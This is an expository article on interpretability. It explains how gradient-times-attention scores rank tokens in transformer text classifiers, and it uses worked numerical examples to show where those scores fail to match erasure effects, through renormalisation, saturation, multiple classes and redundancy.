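# Gradient-times-attention scores for ranking tokens in transformer classifiers, and what they fail to measure

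## Attention weights, gradients and the question of which tokens mattered

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative reviews, or news about business or world affairs. Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, and many of those contain a component called attention, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every word or word fragment of the input. Many papers have treated these numbers as a list of the words that the decision depended on, and researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that reading is sound. One suggestion from that debate is to multiply each attention number by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to that number, and to rank the words by the product, called the gradient-times-attention score.

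### From text to weighted sums

A classifier begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network learned in training. The word "bank" enters the network with the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit, and each layer then adjusts them based on the surrounding words. The vector at a token's position therefore soon carries information about other tokens as well, which makes it harder to tell which tokens mattered.

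Attention does much of this mixing. The version in nearly all current models comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a network that relies on attention to pass information between positions. From the current vector at each position the network computes three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, which yields one score per position, and divides by the square root of the key's length to keep the scores from growing too large. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights: raise *e* to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the value vectors in those proportions:

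output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here αⱼ is the attention weight on position j and vⱼ is the value vector there. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so each gives the proportion in which a value vector is mixed into the output, regardless of what that vector contains. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector full of near-zeros adds almost nothing to the output, while a weight of 0.09 on a large one may add a lot. Whether that addition pushes the decision towards "positive" or "negative" depends on how the rest of the network processes it.

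An attention head is one such computation, with its own learned matrices. A transformer runs several heads in parallel, combines their outputs, adds the result to the vector already at each position, and passes each position's vector through a small network. These steps make up one layer, and the model stacks several of them. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six layers of eight heads. The smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has twelve layers of twelve heads. Each of these 144 heads has its own weight for every pair of positions.

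### Three designs of classifier

The meaning of "a token's attention weight" depends on where the attention layer sits in the model. In the simplest design, a single attention layer sits on top of some other encoder. It takes a weighted sum of the word vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into class probabilities. Each token has exactly one weight, applied one step before the decision, which makes this the most favourable design for testing whether attention weights show which tokens mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied this design with a recurrent encoder, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions, so the vector at each word may carry information from the whole text. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also tried convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its close neighbours, and models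 with no encoder at all.

Attention weights are harder to interpret in a transformer encoder. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, still gives its family a central place among models for fast decisions. Every position in BERT can draw on positions to its left and right. The input begins with a special classification token that stands for no word, and the decision is based on the final vector at that position, as *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) explains. Every head in every layer has its own attention weight from the classification token to a word such as "superb", and in the upper layers the vector at "superb" also carries information from other tokens. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) measured this mixing on a scale where 0 means that a single input token influences an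 internal vector and 1 means that all of them influence it equally. Transformer classifiers averaged 0.76 on film reviews and 0.48 on newsgroup posts. Recurrent models scored 0.71 and 0.75, so the problem is not limited to transformers.

An autoregressive language model reads from left to right and predicts the next token at every position. It sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Such a model needs no separate output layer for the classes, because it can generate the name of the class as its next token. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, gave GPT-2 the text, then a fixed question, then a separator, and trained it to predict a one-word label such as "positive". That word is the label token, and the place where the model predicts it is the output position. The prediction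 is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities for the labels only, one can apply the softmax to their scores alone, as *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) does. *Koa-decision* (2026) reports a production system that emits each decision as one output token. Adding a question to the input complicates the ranking of tokens, because the question's words also receive attention weight, which leaves less of the total of 1 for the text.

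### What a gradient adds

The decision function is the single number being differentiated, for instance the probability of the predicted class. Its gradient with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which that number changes as the weight changes, with everything else held fixed. Suppose a model gives a review an 80% chance of being positive, and the gradient for the weight on "superb" is 0.5. Raising that weight by 0.01 then raises the probability by about 0.005. A negative gradient would mean that more weight on the word lowers the probability. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the weights at once, which takes little computation.

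Gradient-based estimates hold only for small changes. A gradient is the slope at the current attention weight, so it may not predict the effect of reducing that weight from 0.6 to zero. Slopes also flatten when a model is nearly certain. In a two-class model that uses a sigmoid to turn one score into a probability p, the slope of p with respect to that score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When a model confidently classifies a review as positive, the words that determined the classification can therefore have tiny gradients.

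Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish an output's sensitivity to an input from the input's contribution to that output. A gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the input changed. Estimating contribution also requires the input's value, which is usually multiplied by its gradient. The gradient-times-attention score applies this method to an attention weight, multiplying the weight by its gradient.

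### How attention came to count as explanation

Attention weights were an obvious candidate for explaining a model's decision because there is one per token, they look like percentages, and the model already computes them. Early translation systems with attention produced attractive pictures showing words lined up with their translations. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a "side benefit". By 2019, it was common to shade a text's high-attention words and treat the shading as the reason for the prediction.

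Jain and Wallace tested the assumption that attention explains a model's decision. If it does, they reasoned, attention should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do, and different attention weights should lead to a different output. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention and gradient rankings was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simple encoder that does not mix words, it was around 0.65 on both. They then shuffled the attention weights of trained models and often saw little change in the output. They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and usually found some. In one negative review, the model's attention fell on "waste", but weights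 concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction. There were exceptions, notably records of diabetic patients, where a few telling words seem to determine the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the swapped weights. A trained model computes attention with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the resulting weights by hand, separately for each text. This showed that other weights could give the same predictions, but not that a model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole adversarial models to give the same predictions with different attention. This worked, though the attention differed less than in the hand-made cases. They then used the weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film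 reviews it scored 0.905 (out of 1) with ordinary attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, which suggests that ordinary attention carried real information about the words. On anaemia records, however, the adversarial weights did just as well. They also found that some of the news tasks hardly needed attention, so results on those tasks could not settle the question. They concluded that attention may provide *an* explanation, but that people seeking the one true explanation of a decision should be wary, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

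Researchers still disagree about whether attention shows which tokens mattered. Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention to find the important input words when other methods exist for that purpose. Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken, and that a suitably reduced form of it does play a causal role. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made small autoregressive models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to those tokens rose by 16–24%, at least at short range, but prediction did not improve overall. This is evidence against using attention to steer predictions, but the test concerned function words in next-word prediction, which is a different problem from identifying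 which word made a review negative.

### Faithfulness and erasure

Both sides of the dispute judge explanations by their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what drove the model's output. Faithfulness is separate from whether an explanation would convince a human reader, which is usually called plausibility. It is also separate from whether the model was right, since, as Serrano and Smith point out, an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. For example, if a classifier calls a review positive because of a stray comma, a faithful explanation identifies the comma.

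Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a model's output, so researchers mostly use erasure, which means removing something and measuring how the output changes. For a single token, Bastings and Filippova write the effect as the model's output on the full text minus its output with that token's vector set to zero. Researchers can also erase an attention weight inside the model by setting it to zero. The remaining weights then no longer sum to 1, so researchers usually rescale them until they do, which is called renormalisation. For example, if the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the first is erased, the others become 0.73 and 0.27. Serrano and Smith renormalise because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training.

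Removing a token from the input removes its influence everywhere, while zeroing an attention weight leaves whatever information the token has already passed to its neighbours. Removing a token also makes the network recompute its attention over the remaining tokens, unless the experimenter freezes the attention weights. For this reason, Huang and Chan (2026) run their tests both ways in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

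Erasure is also an imperfect measure of which tokens mattered. A text with tokens removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either may change nothing, because the other suffices. One could erase every combination of tokens, but a 20-token sentence has over a million. Even erasing one token at a time takes 501 runs of the model for a 500-token text. Attention weights and gradient-times-attention scores are appealing as proxies for the effect of erasure because they are easy to compute.

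### Order, amount and direction

Someone who asks which tokens mattered may want their order of importance, the size of each token's effect, or its direction, and a method may provide one of these without the others. In an invented example, a model gives the review "thin plot, superb acting" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Erasing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.35, erasing "acting" lowers it to 0.77, and erasing "plot" lowers it to 0.79, while erasing "thin" raises it to 0.92. Subtracting each of these from 0.80 gives effects of 0.45, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.12. The signs show that "thin" counted against the positive prediction and the other three words counted for it. Ranked by size of effect, ignoring sign, the order is "superb", "thin", "acting", "plot".

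Suppose a method gives those four words scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The scores rank the words correctly by importance, but they are poor measures of how much each word mattered. They put "thin" almost level with "superb" when its effect was about a quarter as large, and they get the direction of its effect wrong. Such scores are good enough for somebody debugging a model who wants to see which five tokens to look at first, but not for somebody who wants to say that one word accounts for half of a decision, or for an auditor who needs to know whether a word in a loan application helped or hurt the applicant.

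Even the order of the tokens depends on how we treat those that oppose the prediction. "Thin" ranks second by size of effect but last by support for the prediction. Attention weights cannot show this difference because they are never negative. One reason to add gradients is that they can be negative. Jain and Wallace discarded direction by using the absolute value of each gradient and an unsigned distance between outputs, and Kendall's τ compares only order. Their correlations are therefore evidence about rankings, not about the amount or direction of each token's effect.

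## What the product of gradient and attention computes

Serrano and Smith proposed the gradient-times-attention score as an alternative to plain attention, to help test whether attention gives the highest ranks to the tokens that a decision depends on. They could not erase every combination of tokens, so they compared attention with other rankings that were easy to compute. If one of these regularly placed the important tokens higher, attention could not be the best guide available.

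### Three rankings of the same tokens

Let aᵢ be the attention weight on token i, and d the decision function. The three rankings are:

- by attention, with the largest aᵢ first;
- by gradient, with the largest gᵢ = ∂d/∂aᵢ first;
- by the product, with the largest aᵢgᵢ first.

Serrano and Smith added a random order as a baseline, and they did not treat any of the rankings as the true order of importance. In some of their models the items are whole sentences instead of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same. Their decision function is

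d(x) = exp(maxₖ xₖ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

Here x is the list of raw scores the model gives to the classes, and k runs over the classes. The numerator is the term for the highest-scoring class and the denominator is the usual softmax sum, so d is the probability of the predicted class.

The gradient and the product can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose token A has an attention weight of 0.98 and a gradient of 0.1, while token B has a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 0.5. The gradient ranks B first, because a small increase in attention on B would raise the probability five times as much as the same increase on A. The product ranks A first, with 0.098 for A and 0.01 for B, because B has very little attention to remove. The gradient is a rate, in probability per unit of attention, so multiplying it by the attention weight gives an amount of probability.

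A transformer has many attention weights per token, and therefore many products per token, which have to be combined. In *Grad-SAM*, Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) applied the method to BERT, set negative gradients to zero, and then averaged the products over all layers, heads and positions. They looked for tokens that already receive a lot of attention and for which more attention would raise the class score further. They used the raw class score as the decision function rather than the class probability, which affects how accurate the products are.

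### The value vector inside the gradient

The motivation given by Barkan and colleagues makes the product sound like a combination of two separate clues. For a single attention head, however, the gradient has a simple formula, which gives the product a more definite meaning. The head's output o is the weighted sum of value vectors, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. If aᵢ rises by a small amount ε and the other weights stay as they are, the output changes by εvᵢ. The effect on d of any small change in o is the dot product of that change with ∂d/∂o, the vector that points in the direction in which d rises fastest. It follows that

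gᵢ = vᵢ · ∂d/∂o  and  aᵢgᵢ = (aᵢvᵢ) · ∂d/∂o

Token i adds the vector aᵢvᵢ to the head's output, so the score measures how far that vector points in the direction that raises the decision. More precisely, the score is the length of the vector's projection onto that direction multiplied by the length of ∂d/∂o, which is the same for every token in the sum and does not affect their order.

The identity is exact for any number of layers above the head, because ∂d/∂o accounts for all of them. It is also standard. *FlashAttention* (2022), which describes a fast way to compute attention on graphics processors, derives it as a step in training, and *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) still uses it. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) derives it for GPT models. Anyone whose software does not expose the gradients of the attention weights can compute them from the value vectors and ∂d/∂o.

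The derivation in *FlashAttention* also implies that the products for one head and position add up to o · ∂d/∂o. This total is generally neither 1 nor d, so a token's product is not a share of the predicted probability.

Attention weights alone don't show whether a token's value vector affects the decision. For example, suppose the value vectors have two components and ∂d/∂o is (0.5, 0), so only the first component matters to the decision. A comma has an attention weight of 0.7 and a value vector of (0, 2), while the word "superb" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of (3, 1). Attention ranks the comma first, but the gradient-attention product is 0.7 × 0 = 0 for the comma and 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for "superb". The comma adds a longer vector to the output than "superb" does, but in a direction that doesn't affect the decision.

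Real models do put large attention weights on small value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and measured the length of each value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. BERT gave large weights to its classification and separator tokens and to punctuation, but their vectors were short, so they contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06, or almost none, for ordinary tokens. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, though they did not get less attention. In autoregressive models, the first token of the text often receives much of the attention. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that across five such models, the first token's value vector was typically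 5–30% as long as others in the same head.

A token's contribution depends on the direction of its value vector as well as its length. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) measured each token's contribution by projecting aᵢvᵢ onto the layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained about 5% of the variance in these contributions. With the first token left out, they explained 45%, and multiplying them by a measure of alignment with the output raised this to 83%. Even a short value vector can affect predictions. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse, apparently because that vector counteracts the small contributions of many other tokens.

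Their measure resembles the gradient-times-attention score but projects onto a different direction. A token can contribute a great deal to a layer's output without affecting the choice between "positive" and "negative", and only a projection onto ∂d/∂o accounts for that choice. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a sentiment classifier that has one attention layer. For one text, "popular" ranked as the most important word by attention, but not by the other methods they tried, which were based on word-vector gradients or on deleting words. In this model a linear layer W follows the attention, so if W·vᵢ = 0, token i contributes nothing to the output, no matter how much attention it receives.

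Here gᵢ is the gradient for the attention weight, after the softmax. The gradient for the raw attention score, before the softmax, is aᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ is the attention-weighted average of the gradients. It can be zero even when gᵢ is large. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the raw score of one of the first two tokens moves attention to the other, so the output stays the same. Gradient times attention would still give both tokens the same positive score.

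Katz and Wolf's maps for GPT-2 use the raw-score gradient, so they are closely related to the product but not identical to it. For the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", with "tomato" as the target, attention in one head was highest on a line break at the start, while the gradient map highlighted the link from "of" to "tomato".

### An estimate of what erasure would do

The product also estimates the result of an erasure that nobody has run. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at the current point as a straight line, predicts that lowering aᵢ all the way to zero will lower d by about aᵢ × gᵢ:

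d(now) − d(with aᵢ = 0) ≈ aᵢgᵢ

This calculation holds the other attention weights fixed. Renormalised erasure increases them, so its first-order estimate is different. *WISH* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, splits that estimate into one term for the attention taken away, which is the gradient-times-attention score, and another for the attention that the remaining tokens gain.

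Researchers have used the same shortcut for other parts of a network. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) attaches a multiplier to each attention head and uses the model's sensitivity to that multiplier as a proxy for the effect of removing the head. The same idea applies to a single attention weight: if we multiply aᵢ by ξ, the derivative of d with respect to ξ at ξ = 1 is aᵢgᵢ. *AtP* (2024) traces this kind of estimate back to work on pruning neural networks in 2016 and 2017. Its own version estimates the effect of replacing an internal value with one from a second prompt, and covers every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

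The estimate's accuracy depends on how much the slope changes as the attention weight goes to zero. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) derives the error for erasing a token's whole internal vector. The true effect equals the vector times its gradient, minus a remainder that depends on the function's curvature somewhere between the current vector and zero. The same theorem applies to a single attention weight. If the decision function is linear in aᵢ, the remainder is zero and the product is exact. Otherwise the remainder can differ from token to token, so it may distort the ranking of tokens as well as the size of their estimated effects.

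### When the order is exactly right

In one family of classifiers the remainder never changes the order. Suppose the decision depends on a single number, the margin

m = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is a fixed number for each token, and suppose d = F(m) for some function F that always slopes upwards. The sigmoid is one such function. A short calculation then shows that the product ranks the tokens exactly as erasing them one at a time would.

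The gradient for token i is F′(m)uᵢ, where F′(m) is the slope of F at the current margin, so the score is F′(m) × aᵢuᵢ. Since F′(m) is positive and the same for every token, ranking by score means ranking by aᵢuᵢ. Setting aᵢ to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged takes the margin from m to m − aᵢuᵢ, so the true drop in the decision function is F(m) − F(m − aᵢuᵢ). Because F slopes upwards, a larger aᵢuᵢ gives a larger drop, so ranking by true drop produces the same order as ranking by score.

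The binary classifier in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) gives each token a polarity score, the dot product of the token's vector with the weights of the final layer. The model adds up these scores, weighted by attention, and passes the total through a sigmoid. For a text that the model classifies as negative, the argument works with all the signs reversed.

For example, an invented review has three tokens, "fun", "superb" and "slow", with a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), u = (1, 4, −2) and d = sigmoid(m). The margin m is 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.6, so d = 0.832. The slope of the sigmoid there is 0.832 × 0.168 = 0.140.

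| Token | Attention aᵢ | uᵢ | Gradient gᵢ | Score aᵢgᵢ | True drop in d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | 0.6 | 1 | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| superb | 0.3 | 4 | 0.559 | 0.168 | 0.233 |
| slow | 0.1 | −2 | −0.280 | −0.028 | −0.026 |

Attention ranks "fun" first, while the product and erasure both rank "superb" first and "slow" last, with a negative score. But the product's score is 72% of the true drop in probability for "superb" and 83% for "fun", and its score for "slow" is slightly too large in magnitude. These errors arise because the sigmoid is steepest at a margin of zero. Erasing "superb" or "fun" moves the margin towards zero, so the probability falls faster than the slope at 1.6 predicts. Erasing "slow" moves the margin away from zero, where the curve is flatter, so the probability rises less than predicted.

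The result extends to groups of tokens because their contributions to the margin add up. Erasing the two tokens with the highest scores lowers the margin more than erasing any other pair. Here, erasing "superb" leaves a margin of 0.4, and also erasing "fun" lowers it to −0.2, which flips the decision. No other pair or single token flips the decision when erased.

If the decision function is the margin itself instead of a probability, the amounts are right too. The scores in the example become 0.6, 1.2 and −0.2, exactly what each token contributes. The classifier studied by Lopardo and colleagues is linear in this way. They also analysed LIME, which deletes random words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, the leading term of LIME's result for a word is proportional to aᵢ·W·vᵢ, which is the gradient-times-attention score for this classifier up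 to a constant factor. The two methods therefore give roughly proportional scores for long texts, at least in a model this simple.

The exact result holds only if d refers to the same class before and after the erasure. Serrano and Smith's formula always uses the highest-scoring class. Suppose that erasing a token moves the margin of a two-class model from 1.6 to −3. The probability of the original class falls from 0.832 to 0.047, but the formula returns the probability of the other class, 0.953. The increase from 0.832 to 0.953 can be misread as a gain in confidence, even though the erasure reversed the prediction.

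### Several classes and later layers

With three or more classes, the predicted class has several rivals, and no single margin describes its lead over all of them. Suppose a news classifier gives a text raw scores of 0 for business, −1 for world affairs and −4 for sport, so the probability of business is 0.72 and that of sport is 0.01. The word "shares" contributes −1 to the world affairs score. The word "merger" contributes −6 to the sport score, and a constant of 2 in the final layer brings that score to −4.

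Erasing "shares" raises the score for world affairs to 0 and lowers the probability of business by 0.23. Erasing "merger" raises the score for sport to 2, which makes sport the most likely class and lowers the probability of business by 0.61. Gradient-times-attention ranks the two tokens in the wrong order, with 0.19 for "shares" and 0.06 for "merger". The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and sport is so unlikely at first that small changes in its score barely affect the probability of business.

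This affects the original experiments because Serrano and Smith's tasks have five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith also renormalise the remaining weights after each erasure, which can change the order even with two classes. Without renormalisation, only the number of classes could make the order wrong, because their final layer is linear. The order should then still be nearly right when one rival class is far ahead of the others and stays ahead after the erasure, since the other rivals have little effect. The products would be exact in such a model if the decision function were the raw score of the predicted class, which is what Barkan and colleagues use. But that score ignores the rival classes, so "shares" and "merger" would both score zero, as neither changes the raw score for business.

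Nonlinear layers above the attention cause a similar problem even with two classes. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative. If a token's contribution keeps a unit's input negative, the gradient through that unit is zero, but erasing the token may make the unit active. Transformers also rescale their internal vectors in a step called layer normalisation. Edin and colleagues point out that when one component is removed, this step amplifies the remaining ones, which can hide part of the effect of removing it. Erasing a weight in a lower layer can also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, in the layers above. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors may build up across layers in this way, and their proofs cover only a single layer.

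## Why the scores are not amounts of importance

In the invented review with "fun", "superb" and "slow", the gradient-times-attention scores ranked the words in the same order as erasure, but the score for "superb" was 28% too low. That was a favourable case, with two classes, one attention layer and an erasure that left the other weights unchanged. Real classifiers rarely meet all three conditions, and when they don't, the errors can be much larger. A more basic problem is that researchers don't agree on what the correct amounts would be.

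### Rescaling the remaining weights

Serrano and Smith renormalise the remaining weights after each erasure. They give no formula for how this changes a token's effect, but a short calculation supplies one. Erasing token i and dividing the other weights by 1 − aᵢ turns the head's output o into (o − aᵢvᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ). Subtracting this from o leaves aᵢ(vᵢ − o)/(1 − aᵢ), and taking the dot product with ∂d/∂o gives the first-order estimate

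d(now) − d(erased and rescaled) ≈ aᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)/(1 − aᵢ)

where ḡ = a₁g₁ + … + aₙgₙ, as before. The numerator is the gradient for the raw attention score, which makes sense, because lowering one raw score a little also hands attention to the other tokens in proportion to their weights.

A token's estimated effect now depends on whether its gradient is above or below the average. Here are the same three words again, with a = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and u = (1, 4, −2):

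| Token | Score aᵢgᵢ | True drop, no rescaling | Estimate with rescaling | True drop with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | 0.084 | 0.101 | −0.126 | −0.092 |
| superb | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.144 | 0.193 |
| slow | −0.028 | −0.026 | −0.056 | −0.049 |

"Fun" counts in favour of a positive review, but less than the attention-weighted average. Removing it changes the weights on "superb" and "slow" to 0.75 and 0.25, raises the margin from 1.6 to 2.5, and makes the review look more positive. So the sign for "fun" changes, and the order goes from "superb", "fun", "slow" to "superb", "slow", "fun". Something similar happens in nearly every text, because the numerators aᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ) always add up to zero. Unless all the gradients are equal, at least one token will seem to oppose the prediction, even in a review that contains only praise.

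If rescaled erasure is the standard, ranking by the corrected formula solves the problem and needs no additional gradients. In a two-class model with a single margin, the formula gives exactly the right order, for the same reason that the plain product does without rescaling.

Decision flips are less sensitive to rescaling. If the final layer is linear and adds no constants, rescaling multiplies every raw class score by the same positive number. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so rescaling doesn't change whether an erasure flips the decision. The final layer in Serrano and Smith's models is linear, so rescaling can affect their counts of decision flips only through any constants in that layer.

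### Slopes and finite changes

The slope at the current point may give almost no information about the effect of a large change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This flattening around the input is usually called saturation, as in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020).

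A sigmoid is almost flat when the margin is large. Suppose "superb" contributes 10 to a review's margin and the other words contribute −2 in total. The margin is 8, the probability of "positive" is 0.9997, and the slope is 0.000335, so "superb" gets a score of 0.0034. Erasing "superb" without rescaling reduces the margin to −2 and lowers the probability by 0.88, about 260 times the score.

This does not change the order of tokens within one text, because every token's score includes the same tiny slope as a factor, but it does distort comparisons between texts. In a review with a margin of 0, a word that contributes 1 gets a score of 0.25, about 75 times the score of "superb" above, though erasing it lowers the probability by only 0.23. Averaging scores over a dataset to find its most important words would therefore give most of the weight to texts on which the model was undecided. Using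 the raw class score as the decision function removes the saturation of the final sigmoid or softmax, but not flat regions deeper in the network.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors for a closely related estimate, which predicts the effect of replacing an internal component's activation with its activation on another prompt. The paper tested language models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. Kendall's τ between estimated and true rankings was between 0.35 and 0.72. The highest τ came from a factual-recall task where the error in effect size was 52%, so an estimate can rank components fairly well even when it predicts the sizes of their effects poorly. But one attention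 head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small. These components are attention heads and neurons rather than tokens, so the figures show only how badly slopes can predict finite changes in real transformers.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network above the component and correct for it with a second-order term. For an attention weight, the corrected estimate would be aᵢgᵢ − ½aᵢ²hᵢ, where hᵢ is the rate at which the gradient changes. In the three-word review, this raises the estimate for "superb" from 0.168 to 0.235, close to the true drop of 0.233. The correction helps little under heavy saturation. In the review with a margin of 8, it raises the estimate from 0.0034 to only 0.020, while the true drop is 0.88. Zhang and Wang found a similar limit on one task with the model Pythia-410M, where a single correction increased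 the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

The softmax also creates flat regions. *AtP* reports that first-order estimates miss many important queries and keys, because a softmax that already gives one token nearly all the attention barely responds to small changes. The paper's method corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The gradient-times-attention score takes its gradient after the softmax of its own head, so that softmax causes no error, but softmaxes in higher layers still can.

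### Integrating along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues propose a more general remedy, called integrated gradients. They average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the input, instead of taking it only at the input, and multiply each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. A feature that mattered early on the path gets credit even if the function is flat by the end. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

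Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied this to attention weights. They scale all the attention weights in a layer of BERT up from zero to their actual values in 20 steps. The score for a weight is

aᵢ × (average of ∂d/∂aᵢ at 5%, 10%, …, 100% of the actual weights)

The gradient-times-attention score uses only the last of these 20 gradients. In the review with a margin of 8, integrating over all 20 raises the score for "superb" from 0.0034 to 0.62, and the other words' scores total −0.12. Together, these scores account for the rise in probability from 0.50, when all attention weights are zero, to 0.9997.

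The integrated scores are much better as amounts, but they still don't measure the effects of erasure. Erasing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.88, while its integrated score is 0.62, because erasure starts from the full text and integration starts from no attention. In a two-class model with a single margin, the integrated scores are the original ones multiplied by a common factor, so the order stays the same. Integration can change the order in deeper networks, where different tokens saturate different units.

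Hao and colleagues have some evidence that integration helps there. They ranked BERT's attention heads by integrated scores and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy on a three-class inference task was about 60%, compared with about 40% when they ranked heads by a version of gradient times attention without integration. The two methods otherwise performed comparably, and the experiment tested rankings of whole heads, not of individual tokens.

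The main drawback is the extra computation. Twenty steps require 20 forward and backward passes instead of one, although Hao and colleagues needed only about a second for a 128-token text on one graphics processor. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of steps between 20 and 300. Integrating separately for every head takes far more computation, and Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of processor time per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

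The starting point, where all the weights are zero, is also questionable. Such weights never occur in training, which was Serrano and Smith's reason for rescaling, and the model's output there is not necessarily neutral. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that in a standard transformer the other heads and the connections that bypass attention stay active, so the scores may be measured from a different baseline for each text. A score of 0.3 therefore need not mean the same thing in two different texts.

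### When either word would do

When a review contains redundant words, such as "superb" and "wonderful", both gradient-times-attention scores and single-word erasures understate their importance. Suppose each word contributes 5 to the margin and everything else contributes −2. Erasing either word leaves a margin of 3 and lowers the probability by less than 0.05, but erasing both lowers it by 0.88. Each word's gradient-times-attention score is only 0.0017, while its integrated score is 0.31.

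Redundancy of this kind is common in text. Serrano and Smith suggest that it partly explains why removing the most-attended item rarely changed a decision. For example, a question about sport may make its subject clear in several sentences, any of which is enough on its own.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when an attention head is removed, later parts of the model often make up for some of its effect, partly through layer normalisation and partly through neurons that counteract the removal. In such cases, even measuring the effect of actually removing the head will understate what it contributed in the intact model.

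The softmax also compensates, as in Edin and colleagues' example, where attention moves between two tokens with equal values. They allow for this in the backward pass by adjusting the softmax gradient, holding layer normalisation fixed and normalising gradients. They report state-of-the-art results at locating the parts of a model that perform a task. But when Zhang and Wang tested how well the same method measures the amounts for individual heads, it did significantly worse than the ordinary first-order estimate on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that it was designed for a different purpose, and a method can evidently be good at finding the right parts but poor at measuring them.

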